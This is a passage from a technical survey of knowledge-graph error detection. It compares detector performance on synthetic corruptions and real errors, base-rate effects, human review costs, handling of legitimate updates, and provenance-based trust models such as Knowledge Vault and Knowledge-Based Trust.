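People are much slower, taking several minutes to check each triple according to Shami and colleagues. At three minutes each, ten million checks would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people. Many organizations can therefore afford to use language models, but they have to pay again whenever facts go out of date and need rechecking.

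One way to cut the cost is to run a cheap filter first and send only the most suspicious triples to the language model. If an embedding model passes on the 5% it scores worst, SHARP's cost falls to between $3,000 and $5,500. But the language model would then never check false triples that get a good embedding score, such as Candidate B, which it could otherwise reject.

A model's verdicts can also be used to direct human checking. In *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation*, Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello consider language models too unreliable to estimate a graph's accuracy directly. They instead use the models' combined predictions to sort triples into groups for sampling, so a wrong verdict puts a triple in the wrong group but doesn't decide whether it counts as true.

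## Do detectors that pass on random corruptions also find real errors?

Most published scores for error detectors come from tests on false triples that researchers made themselves. The search agent in *AgentKGV* did much worse on the real errors in a company's graph than on made-up ones. Embedding models show a similar drop, and its size depends on how researchers make the false triples.

### The usual test

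Researchers usually start with a graph they assume is clean. They corrupt copies of some of its triples, typically 5% to 40%, and add them to the graph unmarked. The detector ranks all the triples by how suspicious they look, and the researchers measure its precision among the top 1% or 5%.

The false triples may be random corruptions, such as (Titanic, directedBy, Google), or one of two kinds that are harder to detect. A *type-consistent corruption* uses an entity that already occurs with the same relation, as in (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese). A *link-predicted error* is a wrong answer from a model that proposes missing triples.

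The starting graph also has errors of its own. FB15K-237, a common choice, contains (Majel Barrett, profession, Writer), although Barrett was an actress. The test treats this triple as true, so a detector that flags it loses precision.

Even the labels on such errors are debatable. *Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption* lists (George Lopez, profession, Disc jockey) as an error because Lopez is a comedian, but he also hosted a morning radio show in Los Angeles.

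### Swaps that keep the type

In the same paper, Liu, Liu and Hu measured how much the choice of corruption matters. They made two versions of FB15K-237, each with 16,321 false triples added to the original 310,116, so that 5% of the graph was false. One version used random corruptions, and the other used type-consistent ones whose replacement tails tended to have text descriptions similar to those of the original tails.

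Two of the detectors described earlier, CAGED and TransE, were less precise on the type-consistent version than on the random one. Among the 1% of triples that CAGED ranked most suspicious, 94.5% were false in the random version and 63.3% in the type-consistent version. For TransE, precision fell from 90.4% to 61.1%. In the top 5%, it fell from 75.8% to 36.7% for CAGED and from 72.6% to 30.3% for TransE.

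Both detectors still did better than random guessing, which would give 5%. But CAGED caught about 12,400 random corruptions and only about 6,000 type-consistent ones.

Liu and colleagues' own detector, CCA, uses both text and the graph's links. It hides the head or tail of a triple and tries to predict it with two networks. The language model BERT uses the relation's name and the other entity's name and description, while the second network uses a sample of the neighboring links. CCA assigns the triple a lower confidence if the hidden entity is hard to predict or if the vectors from the two networks disagree. Like CKRL, it then gives doubtful triples less weight in training.

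A detector can catch candidate B from the text even when it can't from the links. If the description of *Titanic* mentions Cameron, BERT will predict Cameron as the tail and give Scorsese a poor score.

Liu and colleagues made link-predicted errors by training TransE on part of the graph and using it to complete the remaining triples. Each time, they took one of its top ten answers as the false triple. They call these errors "adversarial noise", though no attacker is involved. Some of the answers may be true facts missing from the graph, which would make the test look harder than it is.

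The table shows precision in the top 5%. KG-BERT is an older detector that uses only text.

| Graph | Detector | Random | Type-consistent | Link-predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | TransE | 73% | 30% | 13% |
| FB15K-237 | CAGED | 76% | 33% | 13% |
| FB15K-237 | KG-BERT | 67% | 34% | 20% |
| FB15K-237 | CCA | 77% | 45% | 24% |
| WN18RR | TransE | 43% | 35% | 31% |
| WN18RR | CAGED | 49% | 39% | 37% |
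| WN18RR | KG-BERT | 81% | 63% | 60% |
| WN18RR | CCA | 81% | 66% | 55% |

CAGED scored 37% on type-consistent corruptions of FB15K-237 in the first experiment and 33% in this one, so differences of a few points mean little. CCA leads CAGED by more than that on both harder kinds of error. But on FB15K-237 it still missed more than half of the type-consistent corruptions and three quarters of the link-predicted errors.

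On FB15K-237, TransE and CAGED did worst on the link-predicted errors, which is unsurprising because TransE produced those errors and CAGED uses the TransE distance in its score. A detector should therefore use different evidence from that used by the software that built or completed the graph.

Most of CCA's advantage comes from text. In a test that mixed the three kinds of error, removing the text predictions cut its precision on FB15K-237 from 53% to 41%, and removing the link predictions cut it to 48%. On WN18RR, removing the text predictions cut precision from 73% to 42%, while removing the link predictions made almost no difference. WN18RR has only about five links per entity, compared with 45 in FB15K-237. Its entities are word senses described by definitions, which probably makes the text unusually informative.

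### Errors that people labeled

*Efficient Knowledge Graph Validation via Cross-Graph Representation Learning* compares made-up and real errors in a single graph. Its method, CrossVal, checks a graph extracted from text against a more carefully curated one. The main experiment checks 148,001 triples from NELL against 2.3 million from YAGO.

CrossVal matches entities in a curated graph and an extracted graph by name, and gives each matched entity one shared vector. It then finds pairs of relations, one from each graph, that never connect the same two entities. Suppose "has neighbor" in the curated graph and "located at" in the extracted graph are such a pair. If the curated graph lists the United States as a neighbor of Mexico, CrossVal creates the false triple (Mexico, located at, United States) and trains on it. Because the two countries are closely related, this is a harder example than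 most random corruptions.

Wang, Ma and Gao, who built CrossVal, had people check NELL triples against Wikipedia until they had 1,250 true and 1,250 false ones. They made a second test set by replacing the real errors with random corruptions. In both sets, recall is the share of false triples ranked in the more suspicious half, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Recall, random corruptions | Recall, real errors |
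|---|---|---|
| TransE | 88.4% | 54.8% |
| CKRL | 88.9% | 53.1% |
| PTransE | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| CrossVal, best version | 92.3% | 64.5% |

Every detector in the study lost between 24 and 36 percentage points. The graph and the true triples were the same in both tests, so most of the drop must come from the kind of error. (A further test, on a medical graph, used only random corruptions, and recall there ranged from 70% to 89%.)

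The detectors also ranked differently on real errors. CKRL was the best of the older methods on random corruptions and the worst on real errors, where it barely beat guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its confidence rule. Real errors usually score clearly better than random corruptions, so training made CKRL more confident in them.

The curated graph, YAGO, helped only where it covered the same entities as NELL. DistMult, an embedding model similar to TransE, caught 52.9% of the real errors when trained on NELL alone and 58.4% when also trained on YAGO. CrossVal's other additions raised this to 64.1%. When Wang and colleagues kept only 30% of the shared entities, recall fell to 51.3%. A private graph whose entities appear in no public graph would gain little from this method.

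### A graph of dementia research

In the CrossVal study, people labeled the triples before the detectors ranked them. In *Guiding Graph Embeddings using Path-Ranking Methods for Error Detection* (Bougiatiotis, Fasoulis and colleagues, 2020), people instead judged what a detector had already flagged. That study's graph has 135,000 triples that software extracted from the abstracts of 68,791 publications on dementia.

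The detector combines PaTyBRED, which judges triples by types and paths, with TransE. It multiplies each triple's training loss by its PaTyBRED score raised to the fifth power. A triple scored 0.9 therefore keeps 59% of its influence on the TransE vectors, and one scored 0.5 keeps 3%.

Three experts read the 100 most suspicious triples alongside the sentences they came from. Each expert judged more than 85 to be errors, and about 8 were correct. One error was (Denmark, PART_OF, Neurons), where the software seems to have matched the abbreviation "DA" to Denmark.

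This result is encouraging, but fewer than 85% of the triples were false, because the experts also counted triples as errors if they were too general or too specific to be useful, such as the true triple (Cells, PART_OF, Medial geniculate body). The experts also did not judge a random sample of the graph. If they would have rejected, say, 40% of randomly chosen triples, then 85% is less impressive than it seems. The evaluation covered only 100 triples, so it does not measure how well the detector finds errors ranked below them.

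In the same paper, Bougiatiotis and colleagues added random corruptions to the dementia graph and measured the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false triple as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. With 10% added errors, the five detectors they tested scored between 0.55 and 0.57, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On WN18, a graph of English word meanings, their own detector scored 0.97.

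They attribute the poor scores to the sparseness of the dementia graph and to the errors it already contained, which the test treats as true. Sparseness can't be the whole explanation, because WN18 is nearly as sparse, with about 3.5 triples per entity compared with 2.8 in the dementia graph. WN18 differs in that it stores many facts in both directions, which makes corruptions easy to spot. Few extracted graphs do this, so a good score on WN18 is a poor guide to how well a detector will find even random corruptions in other graphs.

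### Why real mistakes are harder

Random replacements usually have the wrong type, so a detector can catch them using only types and typical links. Many detectors, including TransE, CKRL and CAGED, also train on random corruptions, so the usual benchmark tests them on the task they trained on.

Real errors more often involve an entity of the right type, as with Barrett's profession. Even when the type is wrong, the graph may label it incorrectly. Wang and colleagues found that NELL had labeled both "Washington" and "two million people" as persons, so the false triple comparing their heights passed the type check. But some real errors do violate type constraints, such as the triple that makes Fred Goodwin the chief executive of Scotland.

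When language models extract graphs, they also make errors that replacing an entity does not reproduce. In the *A Tale of Two Graphs* audit, most of the anomalous triples had a faulty relation.

*Ranked by the Matcher* (2026) counts the actions of a validator that checks graphs extracted from reports on cyberattacks. Impossible pairs of types accounted for 9.7% of these actions on one collection and 13.1% on another. One triple can trigger several actions, and the counts include only what the validator detected, so these percentages are not error rates. The counts would mostly omit false triples with plausible types.

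When researchers corrupt a triple such as (Titanic, directedBy, James Cameron), they leave the original in the graph, and Wang and colleagues point out that it can guide a detector to the false copy. Real errors often lack this clue, because when extraction software misreads a sentence, the correct triple may never have entered the graph. Type-consistent corruptions also leave the original in place, so the scores in Liu and colleagues' harder tests may still be higher than detectors would achieve on real errors.

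Newer tests imitate a wider range of mistakes. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026), which studies how well retrieval works on a faulty graph, replaces relations with vague ones such as "related to", swaps entities of the same type, and reverses meanings, for example by turning "director" into "actor". The last change can produce a true fact, since Scorsese both directed *Taxi Driver* and plays a passenger in it.

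### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still often test new detectors on corrupted benchmarks, as Li and colleagues did in 2025 when they evaluated MAKGED on FB15K and WN18RR. Fewer tests use human labels, and detectors do worse on them.

In FactCheck, Shami and colleagues' benchmark for language models, F1 scores were much lower on DBpedia's own errors than on FactBench's altered triples. Part of this gap comes from the F1 metric itself, which falls when false triples are rarer, as they are in the DBpedia sample.

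*Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a better result. It filters DBpedia triples for use in writing texts about an entity, and up to 98% of the triples it keeps are correct according to manual annotations, but it loses more of the correct triples. The 98% describes only the triples that remain, so the improvement would be large if 15% of the original triples were false and small if 4% were.

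*Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a check that runs after retrieval, on the small set of triples selected for a question. For each triple, the check looks for another path between the same two entities. If the triple's relation almost never accompanies such a path elsewhere in the graph, it reports a conflict. A separate rule flags a second value for relations that normally have only one.

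The check caught between 83% and 100% of the contradictions that Jwa and colleagues added to the selected triples, but most of those contradictions created the second path that the check needs. Among the triples selected for two collections of human-written questions, only 2.5% of those between named entities had a second path.

Jwa and colleagues then built denser sets of triples around 25 errors already in the graph. The check could evaluate 24 of these errors and flagged all of them, but it also flagged 99% of the true triples it could evaluate. Its AUC was 0.52, about the same as guessing. Language models, not people, labeled the triples by comparing them with Wikidata. When GPT-5 relabeled the triples, the number of errors changed, but the AUC was still about 0.53.

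### What a score predicts about planted facts

A score on random corruptions is almost useless for predicting how a detector would handle a planted fact, because an attacker would choose something more plausible. A score on type-consistent corruptions is more informative, since candidate B is a type-consistent corruption. Among the usual test errors, link-predicted ones may be the most similar to planted facts, because an attacker can also use a link-prediction model to choose a falsehood. On FB15K-237, the best detector in Liu and colleagues' comparison caught 24% of link-predicted errors.

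Even this figure may be too optimistic if the true fact is missing from the graph. Jwa and colleagues tested this by altering the graph before the system selected triples for a question. In one test, they replaced the tail of a triple needed for the answer with a false value. On questions from WebQSP, a collection based on real search queries, the check caught 0.2% of these replacements, and 43% of the altered questions ended in a wrong answer that no check caught. In another test, they added a false value beside the true one for relations that normally have one value, and the check caught at least 64% of these additions. An attacker who can only add triples may therefore be much easier to catch when the target fact is already in the graph than when it isn't.

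The number of false triples also matters, because the usual tests add thousands and an attacker may need only a few. If someone planted ten triples like candidate B in FB15K-237, and CCA ranked them as it ranked the type-consistent corruptions, the 5% of triples it ranked most suspicious would include four or five of the planted ones. The other 15,500 or so would nearly all be true.

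## How many true facts does a filter throw away?

Suppose a graph holds a million triples, and 1% of them are false. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 9,000 of the 10,000 false triples. It also flags 5% of the 990,000 true ones, or 49,500. About 15% of the 58,500 flagged triples are false.

Now suppose the only false triples are 100 that an attacker planted. The same detector catches 90 of them but also flags 49,995 true triples, so its precision is 0.18%.

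Precision is much higher in a graph with many false triples. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) describes a graph of 100 million triples extracted from the language model GPT-4.1, an estimated 19.5% of which are false. The table shows the same detector applied to a million triples at each error rate.

| False triples | Flagged | False among flagged | Precision | True triples flagged per false one caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
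| 100 | 50,085 | 90 | 0.18% | 556 |
| 10,000 | 58,500 | 9,000 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 195,000 | 215,750 | 175,500 | 81% | 0.2 |

On NELL-995, precision also rose with the share of false triples. When Zhang made 5% of that graph false, TransE had a precision of 38% among the 5% of triples it ranked most suspicious. Precision was 63% with 10% false and 70% with 15% false.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that detects network break-ins. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still raised false alarms on about one harmless case in 100, and a few rare ones on one in 1,000. The detector in the example would need a false positive rate of 0.9% for half of its flags to be correct in the graph with 10,000 errors, and a rate of about one in 11,000 in the graph with 100 planted triples.

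Precision also depends on which harmless cases a test includes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested a detector with a respectable AUC of 0.88. When 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%. That rose to 11.7% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and fell to 3.9% when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. Testing a graph filter only on typical true triples would likewise overstate its precision.

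A low average false positive rate can hide a similar problem. Jwa and colleagues set their consistency check to raise false alarms on 1% of all the sets of triples selected for questions, but the rate was far higher in the few sets where the check had any evidence to judge.

### Deleting or down-weighting

The simplest filter deletes whatever it flags. In *Less is More* (2025), for example, a language model scores the reliability of each extracted triple, and the system removes those below a threshold. In the graph with 10,000 errors, deleting the flagged triples would cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1% but lose 5% of the true facts. If the losses are independent, at least one necessary triple would be missing for almost 10% of questions that need two true triples and 14% of questions that need three.

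The damage also depends on which triples are lost. *MissDiag* (2026) tested question-answering systems on incomplete graphs and found that losing evidence next to the answer hurt the systems most consistently. Losing what it calls source context could be harmless or even help.

Down-weighting keeps a flagged triple but makes the system less likely to use it. It is hard to decide how much to lower the weight. The detector in the example is 18 times as likely to flag a false triple as a true one (90% against 5%). In the graph with 10,000 errors, a flag raises the chance that a triple is false from 1% to 15%, so the triple is still probably true. But in a test set where half the triples are false, like the one for KGTtm, 95% of the flags would be correct. Someone who took 95% as the detector's confidence would down-weight flagged triples far too much in the first graph.

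Calibrating an embedding model's scores is just as uncertain, because it depends on an assumption about what the false triples look like (*BLADE*, 2026). With planted facts, nobody knows how many there are or what they look like.

Down-weighting also protects poorly against a planted triple that has no competitor. If the only director the graph lists for a little-known film is a planted one, the system may retrieve that triple however low its weight.

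Setting a filter's threshold with triples that people have verified can limit the loss of true facts. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) uses a statistical method of this kind to choose sets of answers, and the method also works for filters. For example, someone verifies 999 true triples, the software ranks them from least to most suspicious, and the threshold is the score of the 990th. On average, at least 99% of new true triples will then pass. The guarantee holds only if the new triples resemble the verified ones, and it does not limit how many false triples pass.

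Even on ordinary test data, a threshold can accept a different share of answers than it was set to accept. Lee (2025), in *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, set several thresholds to accept at least 85% of a model's answers on one set of questions. On a second set from the same graph, the same thresholds accepted between 83.7% and 85.8%. In a graph of a million triples, a shift of one percentage point adds or removes 10,000 flags.

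### How long a queue can people check?

Having people review flagged triples avoids automatic deletion, but it takes a lot of time. *CoVERT* (2022), a collection of fact-checked tweets about COVID-19, estimates that annotators spent about two minutes verifying each tweet. At that speed, reviewing the 58,500 flags takes 1,950 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, or 13 minutes for each error found. In the graph with 100 planted triples, reviewing the flags takes about 1,670 hours, or 18.5 hours for each planted triple found.

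Using several reviewers per item multiplies the hours of work. For *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023), three people rated the names of each of 10,000 entities, which took an estimated 2,500 hours.

It makes sense to set the filter's cutoff by the hours available for review. A team with 40 hours a week can check 1,200 triples at two minutes each, so the filter should send it the 1,200 most suspicious. Precision is also highest among the most suspicious triples, as CAGED's results on NELL-995 showed.

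Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off for vandalism on Wikidata, which receives about ten edits per second, in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*. Their detector ranks edits by how likely the community is to revert them. Patrollers would have to read 29% of the edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% under the tool then in use. They would have to read 9% to find 90% of it, and 4% to find 70%. At two minutes per edit, raising the share found from 90% to 99% adds about 670 hours of reading for every 100,000 edits submitted.

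These recall figures count only vandalism that editors noticed and reverted. *Overview of the Wikidata Vandalism Detection Task at WSDM Cup 2017* (2017) estimated that about 1% of edits in two earlier collections were wrongly labeled harmless, which would mean 800,000 missed cases over Wikidata's history. Editors are more likely to miss a subtle false fact than an obvious prank.

People can't always decide, either. When Trokhymovych and colleagues asked an experienced editor to judge 1,000 edits, the editor was unsure about 245. The sample contained more suspicious edits than usual, as a review queue does. *TripleGrader* (2026), a tool for reviewing extracted triples, has annotators judge whether the source sentence states the triple. A reviewer who only compares a triple with its source can't catch a false source, and neither can a language model that does the same.

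### Which true facts suffer

A filter is unlikely to discard true facts evenly across a graph. *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2021) tested TransE on Hetionet, a biomedical graph, by asking which genes are associated with a disease. Genes with more links tended to get better scores. For diseases with few links, TransE ranked many well-connected genes above genes whose association with the disease was in its training data. Its results for genes with fewer than 200 links were often ten times worse than for those with more than 1,000.

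*Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations* (2022) locates this bias in one part of its model's score. The model, also trained on Hetionet, gives each entity a separate number for its general tendency to have links. That part of the score correlated strongly with the entity's number of links (r = 0.69), while the rest had almost no correlation with it. A detector built this way could reduce or drop the biased part.

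An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for rare entities. *BioBLP* (2023) reports that half the entities in its biomedical graph have six links or fewer, but well-connected entities dominate the usual test scores because they appear in more triples. Suppose triples about rare entities make up 20% of a graph and have a false positive rate of 15%, while the rate for all other triples is 2.5%. The average is still 5%, but 60% of the true triples that the filter flags are about rare entities.

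Not every method has this bias. *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) found that its embeddings predicted links more accurately for entities with few links, probably because the training software sampled every entity equally often. All these studies measured link prediction. Filters that use the same scores probably have the same bias, but direct measurements on stored triples would be better evidence.

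Simple rules about what is usual can also throw away many true facts. Lee tested a rule that allows an entity as a tail only if it already occurs as a tail of the same relation. The rule excluded every recorded answer for 7% of the test questions on FB15k-237 and 28% on WN18RR. For example, it would exclude the fact that Charles Laughton directed his only film if the graph did not already list him as a director.

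Lee also tested a softer version, which penalizes an answer if its head or tail has never occurred in that position with the relation. With a weak embedding model on FB15k-237, the penalty helped identify wrong answers (AUC 0.69). With a stronger model, the AUC fell to 0.36, so it penalized correct answers more often than wrong ones. This reversal disappeared when Lee weighted all relations equally, but it still shows that a penalty tuned on one model can backfire on another.

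Filters on Wikidata may also reject good edits by newcomers. *Building automated vandalism detection tools for Wikidata* (2017) reported that its classifier could cut patrollers' work by 98%, but was heavily biased against new and anonymous editors, regardless of the quality of their work.

### True updates that look like attacks

Charles III succeeded Elizabeth II in September 2022. In a graph that still listed Elizabeth, the new triple (United Kingdom, headOfState, Charles III) would break a limit of one head of state. So would the false triple (United Kingdom, headOfState, Prince William). A type constraint would accept both because both tails are persons, and a language model trained before the succession would reject both. Amended rules cause the same problem. When Wales lowered its default urban speed limit from 30 to 20 miles per hour in 2023, the correct new value contradicted the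 stored one.

Dates can resolve some of these conflicts. *TOKI* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, treats two facts as contradictory only if they give different values for the same entity and relation and their periods of validity overlap, so a reign that ended in 2022 does not contradict one that began that year. But this works only if someone has entered the end date, and a planted triple can have dates too.

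Corrections also contradict what is stored. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, examined 200 changes to Wikidata's entries on English Premier League footballers. Of these, 9% reflected a change in the world, 62% added facts that had been true for some time, and 29% corrected errors. The sample is small and covers four relations, but it suggests that a filter rejecting every contradiction would preserve many old errors.

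Rules about time can easily be too strict. *PaTeCon* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 handwritten time rules on 50,000 Wikidata facts. The rules flagged 107,104 possible conflicts, and 97% of them came from one rule, that nobody can belong to two sports teams at once. But players can belong to a club and a national team at the same time. Rules with narrower conditions, which the researchers' software mined from the data, flagged 971 conflicts.

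*Online Detection of Anomalies in Temporal Knowledge Graphs with Interpretability* (Zhang, Ying and Shao, 2024) describes AnoT, a detector that learns the usual order of events. For example, a person usually wins an election before becoming president, so a recorded election win supports a triple naming a new president. The researchers altered the dates of 15% of the facts, and AnoT's precision in finding them was between 52% and 71% on four graphs. When they removed the part that learns from newly accepted facts, precision fell by four to nine percentage points. The new dates were random, so this test shows little about how well AnoT would catch a false successor with a plausible date.

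Other systems accept the newest value. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that ordinary retrieval served outdated values 15–40% of the time, and that automatically retiring the old value cut this to about zero. That works if no update is malicious, but an attacker's update would also retire the true fact. *PURPOSE* (2026) studies planted text that presents a falsehood as a recent development. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, labeling a conflict as a supported change, a likely intervention by an attacker, or a case with insufficient evidence.

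These judgments will sometimes be wrong, so it helps to be able to undo them. *MEMOIR* (2026) marks a replaced fact as retired and keeps it, so the system can restore it later. Wikidata's editors can similarly mark a statement as deprecated, but Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026), in *WiDiff*, found a reason for only 35% of deprecations, and many of the stated reasons concerned outdated identifiers. Software that reads these marks often can't tell whether a statement was false or merely old.

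A model usually shouldn't be given retired facts. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 72 of 81 questions correctly when given dated links that included old values, and 79 when given a history written as prose.

Researchers could test filters on real updates. *PRISM Edit* (2026), a paper about updating language models, collected 22,708 Wikidata facts that a newer value replaced after January 2023. It also created a false version of each update, with the same date and a value of a consistent type. Comparing the share of true updates that a filter rejects with the share of false ones it catches would show whether it can distinguish real changes from injected errors.

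### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation of a filter should report recall for each kind of false triple, and the false positive rate overall, for rare entities and for recent updates. It should also report the share of true triples lost after any human review, and the accuracy of answers with and without the filter. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends discussing false positives in relation to how common harmless cases are, because the two together determine the workload. It also warns that precision and recall can mislead when a test contains too many attacks.

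Published evaluations usually give only part of the answer. Evaluations of graph detectors typically report precision and recall among the most suspicious triples, so readers have to work out the false positive rate. For CAGED on NELL-995, that rate was about 2.5% when the detector flagged 5% of the graph. Jia and colleagues directly measured the share of true test triples that KGTtm accepted at a threshold of 0.5.

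*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) checks data that software extracted from scientific papers. In its simulated data, 15% of the records were wrong. One of its checks, a model-based audit, caught 72% of the errors and flagged 2.5% of the correct records, so 84% of the records it flagged were wrong. At these rates, if only 1% of all records were wrong, about 23% of the flagged records would be wrong.

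Evidence of how filtering affects answers is harder to find. The original tests of CKRL, KGTtm, CAGED and CCA measured how well these methods judged triples or predicted links, not how accurately a question-answering system performed after filtering. Without measuring that accuracy, a filter that removes nearly everything can look good. *NuggetIndex* (2026) compared ways of handling facts that change over time, and the method with the lowest rate of contradictions in its answers, 0.1%, had a recall of zero.

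## Does it help to weigh triples by where they came from?

Candidate B, the false triple (Titanic, directedBy, Martin Scorsese), conforms to the schema and gets a good plausibility score, but its source may still be a reason to doubt it. If the triple about James Cameron comes from the film's credits and candidate B comes from an anonymous web page, a filter can favor the Cameron triple without relying on types, paths or vectors. To do this, it needs a record of where each triple came from and an estimate of each source's reliability.

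### Attaching a source to a triple

A triple has only three parts, so it can't also record its source. One solution is to use *named graphs*. An RDF dataset can contain many graphs, each with its own name, so a publisher can put all the triples from one source into one graph. Other triples can then use the graph's name to state its source and date.

A newer way is to annotate single triples. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), which reached the Candidate Recommendation stage in April, allows one triple to appear inside another:

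```
ex:Titanic ex:directedBy ex:MartinScorsese .

ex:claim1 rdf:reifies <<( ex:Titanic ex:directedBy ex:MartinScorsese )>> ;
    prov:wasDerivedFrom ex:fanPage ;
    prov:wasAttributedTo ex:extractor3 .
```

The first line asserts that Scorsese directed *Titanic*. The rest creates claim1, which represents that triple as one extractor found it on one fan page. If the triple is doubtful, a filter can remove the first line, and the graph will still record the claim and its source without asserting the fact. Several claims with different sources can refer to the same triple.

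The terms that begin with "prov:" belong to PROV, W3C's vocabulary for provenance. PROV describes things, the activities that produced them and the people or programs responsible. It can record, for example, which program extracted a triple, from which page and on what date.

*Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) distinguishes a Wikidata claim's *qualifiers*, which add context, from its *references*, which give its source. Statements also have a rank (preferred, normal or deprecated). Vitali and Pasqual (2026) explain in *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* that Wikidata can also assert a statement a second time as a bare triple. A KG-RAG system that loads only the bare triples loses the references.

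A claim can be false even when its source is recorded correctly. Vitali and Pasqual give the example "According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC", which names the right source for a false claim. The recorded source can also be wrong, and someone who adds a false triple can add a false source with it.

### Knowledge Vault

The best-known attempts to turn provenance into a probability came from Google about a decade ago. *Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that extracted 1.6 billion candidate triples from the web, using four extractors that read running text, page structure, tables, and site owners' annotations.

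For each triple and extractor, the software computed the square root of the number of sources where the extractor found the triple, and the extractor's average confidence. The square root limits the influence of facts repeated on thousands of pages. A separate classifier for each relation learned how to weight these two numbers, and a final step calibrated its scores. The "true" labels came mostly from Freebase, under the partial completeness assumption.

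Knowledge Vault also estimated how likely each triple was from Freebase alone, using paths between the two entities and a neural network. Adding this prior raised the number of triples with a probability of at least 0.9 from about 100 million to 271 million, about a third of which were not yet in Freebase.

The table shows the AUC with the automatic labels and with labels from human raters.

| Labels | Prior plausibility | Extractors | Both |
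|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 0.943 | 0.872 | 0.959 |
| Human | 0.843 | 0.852 | 0.869 |

The prior looked much better than the extractors on the automatic labels but was slightly worse on human labels, where combining the two helped only a little.

The prior can raise the probability of true facts that have weak evidence. The extractors assigned a probability of only 0.14 to the claim that the hockey player Barry Richter attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison, which increased the probability to 0.61. But the prior would also raise the probability of candidate B, because Scorsese has directed many films.

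### A bad source or a bad reading?

If extraction software misreads an accurate page, a simple count of errors makes the page look inaccurate. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) therefore estimated the accuracy of websites and extractors separately in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. They note that extraction errors are far more common than false statements on the pages.

Their example has eight web pages and five extractors. Four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two falsely give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. The extractors return "USA" and "Kenya" 12 times each, but three of them largely agree with one another, and the other two make most of the mistakes. Once the model discounts those two, four pages support "USA" and two support "Kenya".

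The software first gives every source an accuracy of 0.8. It estimates which extractions match their pages and uses the sources' accuracies to compute how likely each value is to be true. Each source's new accuracy is the average probability of the facts it states. The software then updates its estimates of the extractors and repeats these steps with the new estimates until they stop changing much.

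This is circular, because a source is trusted when the facts it states are likely, and a fact is likely when trusted sources state it. Dong and colleagues rely on the web's redundancy to break the circle, and they also tried setting each source's initial trust by its agreement with Freebase. With the default initial values, separating the two kinds of error did not improve the ranking of triples (the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.439, against 0.454 for a simpler model). With the Freebase values, the area rose to 0.693, against 0.630 for the simpler model. The method seems to work best when the initial trust values come from a curated graph.

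Dong and colleagues applied their method to 2.8 billion triples and scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They checked 100 random websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial or off topic, or because the extractors had misread them. None failed for stating false facts. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy.

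Current work focuses more on extraction by language models. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, use provenance to verify a model's answers, including data it has extracted. They argue that a model's high overall accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer is right, especially when the source text is long. Like other checks against the source text, this can catch a misreading but not false statements in the source itself.

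### Two rival directors

Suppose a source with an accuracy of 0.9 names Cameron as the director of *Titanic*. Cameron and Scorsese are the only candidates, and both are equally likely beforehand. The source would name Cameron with probability 0.9 if he is the director and 0.1 if Scorsese is, so the odds are 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1, for Cameron.

A source with an accuracy of 0.6 that names Scorsese gives odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1, in his favor. The odds from independent sources multiply, so five such sources give 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1.

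| Sources for Scorsese, accuracy 0.6 | Their odds for Scorsese | Result against the one source for Cameron |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.5 to 1 | Cameron, 6 to 1 |
| Five, independent | 7.6 to 1 | Cameron, 1.2 to 1 |
| Six, independent | 11.4 to 1 | Scorsese, 1.3 to 1 |
| Six, all copies of one origin | 1.5 to 1 | Cameron, 6 to 1 |

The sixth source changes the answer. But if all six copied the same page, they amount to one piece of evidence and should count once, which leaves Cameron well ahead.

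The settings in *Knowledge-Based Trust* give agreement between sources even more weight. Its model allows ten false values for each fact instead of one, so two sources that err independently are unlikely to pick the same falsehood. The source for Cameron then gives odds of 0.9/0.01, or 90 to 1, and each source for Scorsese gives 0.6/0.04, or 15 to 1. Two weak sources for Scorsese now outweigh the one for Cameron, since 15 × 15 is 225. If those two sources state nothing else, the next round of estimation raises their accuracy from 0.6 to about 0.69, because the method now assigns their only fact that probability.

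The model also assumes that each fact has one true value, so it has the same trouble with co-directors as a rule that allows only one director per film. However, Dong and colleagues found that the assumption worked well in practice, even for relations with several values.

### Copies and invented corroboration

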